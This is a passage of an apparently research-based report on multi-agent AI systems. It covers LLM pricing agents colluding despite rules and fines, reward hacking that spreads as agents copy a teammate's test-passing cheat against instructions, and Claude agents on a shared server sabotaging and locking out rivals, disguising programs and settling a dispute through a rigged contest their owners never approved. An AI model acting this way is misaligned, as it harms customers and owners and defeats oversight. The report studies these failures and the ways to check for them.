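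The division can also last without an agreement. Seller 2 could return to product A with 20 units and earn 2,000 for one round. But if seller 1 responded by competing again, seller 2 would lose 356 in every later round, so a seller that cares about long-run profit would stay out of product A.

### Written rules and fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put language models in charge of the two firms and prompted them to maximise long-run profit. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all fast models from 2025, and paired each with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes.

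In the first regime, the sellers had no rules about competition. In the second, their prompts prohibited them from coordinating output, dividing the market by product, or holding back production to raise prices. The prompts also included a warning that their decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to sellers that ignored the prohibition.

The third regime used sanctions. A detector written in ordinary code checked the public quantities for signs of coordination, such as sellers changing output in step or specialising in one product. Another program then applied penalties from a public rule file. A seller first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. It could regain good standing by diversifying. Notices in each round gave both sellers' status and advice on how to recover.

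The main measure was a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's output was, compared with the competitive benchmark.

| Result | No rules | Written rules only | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

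The written rules made little difference overall, though with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the tier for all six pairings. They worked mostly by correcting agents' behaviour, since 81 of the 90 runs had at least one enforcement action, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which penalties should deter collusion:

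*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. Applied to a single round of the example, Δ*π* is 356, and a first fine of 35% takes 630 from a profit of 1,800. If the detector catches the division 80% of the time, the expected fine is 504, which is enough. At 50% it is 315, and dividing the market still pays.

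The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices also contained advice for sellers to diversify and avoid lasting specialisation, which was more specific than the written prohibition. Testing the same notices without fines would have separated the two effects.

It is also unclear how much customers gained, because the tier does not depend on prices. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the demand in the example, this split gives a price of 57.5, which is below the competitive benchmark, but it is still uneven enough for tier 4. A detector that flags specialisation could therefore lead to fines for an outcome that is good for customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite risk, that sellers may learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds.

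### When a written rule is enough

Written rules worked better in another experiment. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5-mini agents set prices instead of quantities. Agents with long-term goals charged 57% more than the competitive price. When also instructed to avoid collusion, they charged 29% less than the competitive price, which was close to cost. The same model did worse with written rules in the quantity experiment. The cause of the disagreement is unknown, because the market, the wording and the measure all differed, and Keppo and colleagues had only five runs per condition. Written rules are a weak basis for a guarantee if their effect can reverse from one market to another.

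*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with two stronger measures, using DeepSeek-V3.1. It measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Under a prompt that encouraged high prices, the index was 0.57 with no intervention and 0.24 with a warning that the market was monitored. It fell to 0.08 when the simulation deducted expected damages that grew with past overcharging. Adding a third seller with random prices near the competitive level pushed prices below the benchmark for that larger market. Each result comes from seven runs.

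An agent can recognise that an action may be illegal and still move towards it. In a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination. It also broke 11 truces. The emails were permitted, so a check on who may write to whom would have allowed all of them.

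### High prices without a cartel

A price above the competitive level doesn't prove that sellers are colluding. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, call it collusion only when a seller that cheats faces a response that makes cheating unprofitable. In the example, that response is seller 1's return to competition. To test for such a response, they copy a running market, force one seller to cut its price in the copy, and compare the other seller's behaviour in the two markets.

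Only one of nine prompted pricing models punished the price cut. Others reached high prices through crude rules, and some prices shifted relative to the benchmarks when the researchers changed only the currency unit. Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price kept prices high but ignored price cuts, while some trained against a cheating rival learned to match them. Both kinds could earn the same cartel-level profits when paired with copies of themselves, so a score based only on outcomes would not distinguish them.

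Keppo and colleagues focus instead on the high price, because customers pay it whatever process produced it and regulators cannot reliably inspect that process. Both points are useful, but for different decisions. The price shows whether customers are being harmed, while the forced price cut helps regulators choose a remedy. If an agent charges a high price because it misread the market, better information may help more than a fine designed to break up a cartel.

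Reading the agents' written reasoning cannot replace such tests. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied nine models and found that the one whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but misreported how it reached its decisions.

### Who sets prices and who applies penalties

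An orchestrator that chose both sellers' quantities could prevent the division directly, but it would be fixing output, and therefore prices, for two competitors. If the sellers owned it or paid it a share of their profits, its best choice would be the outcome in the last row of the table, where they earn 3,600 together instead of 2,889.

Central control takes the choice of quantities away from the sellers, but they could still collude through the costs they report. Even an orchestrator designed to produce the competitive outcome would need to know those costs. Suppose it calculates the competitive quantities from the sellers' reports. If both sellers overstate every cost by 10, it sets output at 60 units of each product, and the price is 70, exactly as when they divided the market. The sellers would again have to coordinate, because if only one overstated its costs, it would earn less than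 by telling the truth.

Under a shared protocol, the sellers make their own choices and someone else applies penalties. The sanctions experiment combines this with central control, since a central program enforces the rules but doesn't choose quantities or decide who acts next. Its fines give weaker assurance than a payment ledger because they come after customers have paid and deter only agents that respond to lost profit.

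In a simulation, the enforcer can deduct a fine because it runs the market, but when agents have different owners, somebody needs the authority to collect it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists other sanctions, such as taking away an agent's tools or excluding it from the network. A sales platform could exclude a seller without a court's help, but if there are only two sellers, this leaves customers with one supplier.

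Penalties may also come too late. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied agents that checked each other's work and had begun to waive a verification rule that was impossible to satisfy. The agents kept colluding after the researchers removed the incentive, but in all three models they stopped at once when the researchers fixed the fault that made the rule impossible. Pricing is a different task, but this result is a reason to look for the cause of collusion before raising fines.

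A protocol's designer can change some causes of high prices, such as the number of sellers, without controlling any price. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiments, two sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price, three charged 36% more, four 11% and five 3%. A protocol that new sellers can join easily therefore has an advantage over a closed list of sellers, although adding just a third seller may not help.

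The information sellers can see also affects their prices. When one of two sellers had less access to its rival's past prices, the excess in Keppo and colleagues' experiment fell from 22% to 7%. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every round using a full history that included their rivals' prices. Agents that used summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only periodically moved towards competition.

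Private messages between agents are easier to remove than public prices, because shoppers need the prices to compare offers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that matched prices to the penny through a public listings board after losing every direct channel to each other. Under an open protocol such as UCP, a seller's agent could also pose as a shopper and request a rival's price.

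## Experiments on how errors and cheating spread in central and peer-to-peer teams

Sellers can push up prices just by watching what their rivals charge. Agents on the same team usually see far more, because they read and build on one another's work. One agent's mistake can therefore end up in the whole team's results, and if one agent cheats, the others can copy its method. A lead agent could limit this by reading all the work before the others use it. How much that helps depends on which errors it catches and what the other agents see in the meantime.

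### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent divides the work among three others, reads what they produce and can send them back for up to five rounds. The workers communicate only with the lead.
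- In a decentralised team, three peers debate for three rounds and settle on a shared answer.
- In a hybrid team, a lead directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages directly.

The study covered 260 configurations, each combining one of these five architectures with a model and a benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Every configuration had the same tools, task instructions and computing budget. A team therefore had to divide among its members the budget that a single agent could use alone, and each message between agents left less of it for the task.

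The table gives average success rates on five of the six benchmarks, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Answer a financial analyst's questions | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information across many web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
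| WorkBench | Handle email, calendars and customer records | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |

On the sixth benchmark, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, centralised teams did 19.2% worse than single agents. Independent teams' results ranged from 57% better than a single agent on Finance-Agent to 70% worse on PlanCraft.

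The task mattered much more than the choice between a lead agent and a debate between agents. A financial question can be split up, so one worker can read the news, another can read the company's filings and a third can assess the effect on its operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft. A centralised team gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, but only the third had useful work to do.

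Decentralised teams beat centralised ones on three of the five benchmarks in the table. Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. The two designs tied when they ran on GPT-5.2, the decentralised team did better on Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the centralised team did better on Gemini 3.0 Flash. These results are not evidence that a lead agent makes a team more successful in general.

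### What "error amplification" measures

The case for central control as a safety measure rests on a different result, which Kim and Liu (2026) presented under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature" in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog. They described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and gave figures of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The current version of the paper has values for all five architectures. The last column below is calculated from the success rates.

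| Architecture | Error amplification | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

These success rates roughly match the averages for Finance-Agent, BrowseComp-Plus, WorkBench and PlanCraft. With the other two benchmarks included, single agents average about 46% and centralised teams about 44%.

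The paper defines the amplification figure of 17.2 for independent teams as an estimate of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in the records of each run. A team that made a mistake, argued about it at length and then got the answer right would still score badly. The figure cannot mean that independent teams fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent fails 53.4% of the time and a team that failed at everything would fail only 1.87 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates, which is closer to what most readers would take error amplification to mean, at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

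Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to see which measurements predict a configuration's success. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant before correction for multiple testing, but was not among the three effects that remained significant afterward. This doesn't prove that amplification is harmless, because the study used one value per architecture for every benchmark, which gave the regression only five distinct values.

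The paper's counts of particular errors are better evidence for a lead.

| Error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| An agent leaves out something established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| A calculation drifts more than 5% from the truth | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
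| Agents misread each other or clash over tasks | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Centralised teams made fewer errors than peer-to-peer teams in three of the four rows, by one to three percentage points. Both designs showed most of the improvement over independent teams, so it seems to come from having a lead or a peer check the work. Letting workers in a centralised team message each other directly did not help. Hybrid teams had coordination failures 12.4% of the time.

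Even these counts are weak evidence about safety, because they measure only wrong answers. A wrong answer about a Minecraft recipe is harmless, and the benchmark would record a success if an agent sent confidential files to a stranger and then answered a financial question correctly. The study also included no agents that tried to deceive the others.

The study also didn't test choreography. It compared a team under a lead with peers who debated freely, with no agreed roles or order of messages. A formal protocol could have prevented some of the peers' clashes over tasks, though it would not have corrected their arithmetic. The result therefore doesn't carry over to agents under a shared protocol.

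### How much a checker can catch

A short calculation shows what a central checker could achieve under favourable conditions. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers *n* workers who each do one part of a job. Each part goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one bad part spoils the result. With no checker, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ *np*.

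A single agent fails with probability *p*, so the team fails at most *n* times as often. Now suppose that all work passes through a hub, a central agent that catches and fixes a share *d* of the errors. Each part stays wrong with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and the chance of failure becomes

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n* ≤ *np*(1 − *d*).

If a hub catches a fraction *d* of the errors made by *n* workers, the upper limit on amplification falls from *n* to *n*(1 − *d*). In Banu's example, three workers each have an error rate of 10%, so the team fails 27.1% of the time without a hub. A hub that catches half the errors reduces this to 14.3%.

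When errors are rare, a team without a hub fails about 1/(1 − *d*) times as often as a team with one. If the two amplification figures followed this model, 1 − *d* would be 4.4/17.2, and *d* would be about 0.74. A hub that caught 74% of errors would reduce the failure rate in the example to 7.5%. But Banu warns against using the figures this way, and they don't fit the model. With three workers, amplification can't exceed 3, so 17.2 must measure something else. The value of 0.74 is therefore how good a hub would have to be to produce such a ratio, not an estimate of how good the hubs were.

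The model also treats *d* as a fixed number, although it depends on how much the hub has in common with its workers. Suppose a hub has blind spots covering 10% of cases, in which it would miss any error. If worker errors fall on those cases only by chance, the hub catches 90% of them. If the hub and the workers run on the same model, the cases that confuse one may also confuse the other. Banu expresses the overlap as a correlation *ρ*. With a worker error rate of *p* and a hub that is blind in a share *q* of cases, the chance that an error both occurs and gets through is

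*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The table applies this to the three workers, with *p* and *q* both at 10%.

| Overlap between worker errors and the hub's blind spots | Share of errors the hub catches | Chance that the team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance (*ρ* = 0) | 90% | 3.0% |
| Partial (*ρ* = 0.5) | 45% | 15.6% |
| Complete (*ρ* = 1) | 0% | 27.1% |

With complete overlap, the hub is still blind in only 10% of cases, so it looks as competent as before, but it never catches an error. Banu cites an older experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Using a different model as the hub may help, though it is unclear how much. A different kind of check, such as running the code, is less likely to fail in the same cases as a language model.

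The hub can also add errors of its own. Extending the model, let *h* be the chance that it spoils the result while combining the parts. The team then fails with probability

1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

This can never fall below *h*, however well the hub checks its workers. In the example where the hub catches half of all errors, the team is better off without it once *h* exceeds about 15%. A payment ledger is safer to put in the centre than a lead agent, which has to judge whether work is good. The ledger only has to add and compare numbers, so there are few ways for it to go wrong.

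### Faulty workers and faulty leads

Experiments that plant a faulty agent in a team test resilience more directly. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early example. It tested six existing team designs, built on the now-old models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, arithmetic, translation and text-evaluation tasks. The researchers either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors or inserted errors directly into its messages. They did not tell the other agents about either change.

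With one faulty agent, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams, where agents talk back and forth as equals, and 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. This is limited evidence for having an agent on top, because the faulty agent in a hierarchical team was always a subordinate. In one of the two hierarchical designs, it was one of two debaters working under a judge. In the other, it solved problems and a critic gave the final answer. The experiment shows that a sound judge can often overrule a bad worker, but it did not test a faulty judge.

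Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the judge seeing several versions of the same answer. That advantage doesn't come from the judge's rank, and a lead that gives each worker a different part of the job wouldn't have it. Flat and linear teams could recover most of their losses without a lead. Huang and colleagues told every agent that it could challenge what it received, and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together these changes restored up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable designs, one flat and one linear. The inspector is a central checker, but it doesn't decide who acts next.

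*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses MAS-FIRE, an experiment that injected faults into three team architectures. Teams with stronger models were not always more robust, and the routes that messages took could determine whether an error stayed local. The same work notes that a failed orchestrator does more damage than a failed worker because the orchestrator holds the state of the whole task. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced failures in research, programming, web-browsing and document-retrieval teams. It found an "Orchestrator Bottleneck", in which teams failed more because the orchestrator lost track of the overall plan than because they lacked suitable tools. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, credits central orchestration with consistent planning but lists the orchestrator as a potential single point of failure.

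A weak lead does not always make a team perform badly. In some of their BrowseComp-Plus runs, Kim and colleagues built centralised teams from one strong and one weak model from the same company. For all three companies, the team scored higher when the weak model led and the strong model was the worker. Claude teams, for example, scored 42% this way and 37% with the roles reversed. These leads were honest and worked on research tasks, where a poor plan lowers accuracy. But a lead with the authority to order payments or deletions can do harm through workers that follow its instructions perfectly.

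Material from their workers can also mislead lead agents. How far the damage then spreads depends on who receives the lead's messages and what stored data the agents share. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), another survey, notes that shared memory makes it much harder to return a team to a clean state, because the bad material stays in memory after the message that brought it in is gone.

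### Cheating that spreads by example

In all these experiments, a fault affects only the agent that has it unless someone relies on that agent's work. Cheating can also spread by changing how other agents behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions fixed in advance. They involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

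Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent might add a line that returned the wrong answer for that test's input. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed every visible test and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted code that cheated this way and rejected honest solutions.

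When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's code from the previous round. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. The cause was a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record cheated.

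Among the agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The next table shows how the cheating rate varied with the contents of the record. The rows come from different experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
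| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat with no label and no explanation of how acceptance works | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had read and, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |

Two explanations fit these results. Agents may treat the label as permission to cheat, since they often cited it in their written reasoning, and changing only the label changed how many copied the cheat. They may also copy the cheat because the record shows them code that passed when every honest solution had failed. Permission alone can't explain why most agents copied even a cheat that the automatic check had labelled as rejected.

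Models differed widely in how often they cheated. With one accepted cheat in view, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate went up from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that this ranking may depend on the setting. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

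The habit also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution.

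### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, with no lead and no labels. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

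That comparison is less well controlled than the experiments with labels. Vaid chose where to put the first cheater but not which agents cheated after that, so some of the gap could exist because cheating was easier on some problems. The cheating also did not carry over to the networks' second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Peers could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings. When the planted honest agents warned about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In a smaller experiment with an unlabelled cheat in view, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But the warning had to come before the system accepted the cheat, because the system's verdict influenced agents more than a peer's warning did. In another comparison, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no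 label, and 82% did when it was labelled accepted.

Similar things have happened outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team that shared a library of mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. In another case from 2026, agents shared ways to cheat on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the behaviour seems to have spread through the group, but it is unclear how strongly. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

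### When catching the cheat is not enough

The AI reviewer in Vaid's study approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which makes it an excellent checker by the standard of Banu's model (*d* is about 0.99). It ran on the same model as the workers, so sharing a model does not inevitably lead to shared blind spots when the reviewer has a definite violation to look for. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

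Banu's calculation assumes that workers err independently, but here each cheat raised the error rate *p* of everyone who saw it, even if the reviewer caught it. Suppose 400 agents each submit work to a reviewer that misses one cheat in 172. If 7% cheat, as agents did when working alone, the reviewer faces 28 cheats and has about a 15% chance of accepting at least one. If 34% cheat, it faces 136, and the chance rises to about 55%. A single accepted cheat in the shared record could then push the cheating rate towards 94%.

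A central checker therefore has two jobs. It can keep a cheat out of the final product by rejecting it. It also influences what the other agents learn from, but rejecting a cheat does much less to limit that influence if the code stays visible. A lead whose workers communicate only with it could keep rejected work away from them, and a peer-to-peer system could do the same by filtering its shared record. Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread, but the results make this an obvious next test.

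A wrong acceptance is worse in a central system than in a divided one, because every agent trusts the same verdict. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and sharing honest agents' warnings with the team before it is accepted. Hidden tests also address the cheating that began with an empty record, where agents knew exactly which tests their code had to pass.

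### The advice to coordinate centrally

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends central coordination for teams of agents. Its *Multi-agent orchestration* classes systems in which agents coordinate directly with one another as the least mature, and associates them with deadlocks and inconsistent data. More mature systems have an arbiter to settle conflicts, a register of what each agent can do, and an ordered list of substitutes for each critical agent. AWS also warns against running the control plane, the software that coordinates the agents, as a single copy that keeps its state only in memory, because every agent would lose coordination at once if that copy failed.

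This is advice about keeping a service running, and some evidence supports it for that purpose. Kim and colleagues found fewer coordination failures with a lead than in open debate, though having a lead often didn't improve success. The risk of deadlock is a weaker argument for an arbiter, since ZipperGen's compiled programs avoid deadlock without one.

Redundancy protects against a control plane that crashes, but not against a lead agent that makes a bad decision. A backup that runs on the same model, with the same instructions and the same misleading report from a worker, may well make the same decision. A lead agent also keeps running after a bad decision, so the failure is harder to notice than the crashes AWS plans for.

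The arbiter that AWS describes acts only when agents need a conflict resolved, so it doesn't check their work either. AWS says that at the higher levels of maturity it does not handle every message, which saves time and lets agents keep working through short outages. But a hub reduces errors only in work that passes through it, and agents that copy one another's cheat have no conflict to report. A company that follows AWS's advice still needs to inspect the work itself, for example by running hidden tests on all code before it enters the shared repository.

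AWS recommends regular exercises in which engineers deliberately cause faults to see whether backups take over. These exercises could also test what happens when a lead agent stays online but gives its workers a wrong instruction.

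## Three Claude agents given conflicting orders on one server

The agents in those experiments worked on a common task, so a lead or an arbiter had one aim to serve. Agents with different owners may share only a machine. Anthropic studied this situation in research it published on 13 August 2026, by giving three agents orders that could not all be carried out.

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy had its own virtual machine and access to a fourth machine that held a backend written in Python. Anthropic told each agent to move the backend to a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

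If the live backend can be in only one language at a time, no method of coordination could have satisfied more than one of the three owners. A good method could only have kept the agents from damaging one another's work and alerted someone to the conflict.

### How the conflicts escalated and ended

With every model, the agents soon took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals'. Some locked the others out of the machine, some left programs running that repeatedly shut down rival work, and some disguised their software as another agent's. One copy of Claude Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access and noted that this might hurt "real colleagues", but it also thought that an endless fight would make the backend unusable.

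Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one stopped taking part, and in a truce if all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

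The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, and in some runs an agent won by force and then gave up its control. A truce satisfies a liveness property, that the fighting eventually stops. But the safety property "no agent damages another's work" had already failed by then, and a later truce can't reverse that. The figure also comes from copies of one model facing each other, so it doesn't show how Mythos 5 would fare against an agent that keeps fighting.

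### A truce without the owners

The agents ended their conflict by leaving explanations and apologies on the server, in files and commit messages. They also removed their harmful programs and asked for a person to step in.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead settled the dispute themselves with a contest over which language gave the fastest application. In one run, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the backend.

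This was peaceful, but two owners lost the migration they had ordered, through a contest they had not approved. An agent in this situation can stop and ask a person, so that it neither keeps fighting to carry out its order nor abandons that order by conceding.

### A conflict that nobody planned

Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months earlier, describes the only such conflict that the company's monitoring had found. Faulty software had started several Mythos 5 agents in the same working folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. The agents killed one another's programs, and some disguised their own to protect them. Some believed that an automatic filter was reacting to words in their reasoning.

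These agents were solving mathematics problems, and nobody had given them opposing aims. Sharing a workspace without knowing it was enough to cause the problem. A test of one agent in its own folder would not have revealed it, and the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that current evaluations fail to measure how groups of agents behave.

### Harm that no message carried

The comparison with web services fails here because the companies in the purchase order example could affect one another only through messages. The shipper could send the invoicer a wrong price, but it couldn't log in to the invoicer's computer and delete its program. The three Claude agents could do the equivalent without sending a message.

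If the agents had shared a choreography, with an adapter to check each message, the adapters would have had nothing to check until the agents began to negotiate. Sending no messages breaks no rule about message order, so all three agents would have conformed to their roles while wrecking one another's work. ZipperGen's projection would not have revealed the damage either, because it would all have happened inside one action, "migrate the backend". The fourth machine was the kind of shared store that WS-CDL's designers had avoided, and nobody had set rules for its use.

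Agents can also harm one another through a shared system without attacking anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place in the queue about 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, more than 20,000 requests per accepted job. As with the spending limit, the harm came from the combined total.

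A designer can extend a protocol to cover a shared machine by giving the machine a role in it. To replace the backend, an agent then sends a request to a deployment service, which can refuse. But this doesn't work if agents can bypass the service, for example because they have administrator rights.

### What a channel between agents adds

Anthropic's other experiments show how much it helps agents to know of one another and communicate. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each had its own machine and could write to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million.

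About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within that code, both methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The group had the advantage of choosing where to look, and its members built tools and specialised. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. An agent that missed a flaw didn't damage any other agent's work, so the agents had little reason to conflict.

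Coordination was harder when agents had to build on one another's code. Groups of 10 to 80 agents, sharing a forum and a code repository, spent 12 hours writing a text-based fantasy game. Anthropic tried three sets of instructions: one let the agents form their own teams, one prescribed what kinds of team to form, and one made a single agent "CEO" and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. The CEO's authority existed only in the instructions, so the result is weak evidence about an orchestrator that controls what the other agents can do.

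Results varied more by model than by instructions. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups merged few of them into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and worked extensively on shared files.

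A channel also helps little if agents don't share or believe the decisive facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs, while other models' groups did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In the server conflict, each agent likewise held a fact that the others needed, which was its own order.

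Agents can also be too trusting. When one of four informants lied to an agent that was choosing a route, Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, but the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62% as the lies became more frequent. Sellers with a private channel used it to agree on minimum prices by the third round.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured the effect of a communication channel between agents that each serve a different user. In one of their four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the value the best possible plan would achieve.

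| Who does the work | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that receives every user's request | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Messages helped in this setting but closed less than half of the gap. A record kept on the shared system can sometimes replace direct messages. In a simulated clinic where agents shared a calendar and patients' notes, Opus 5 teams successfully handled 81% of urgent bookings without direct messages and 69.5% with them.

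### What would have kept the three agents apart

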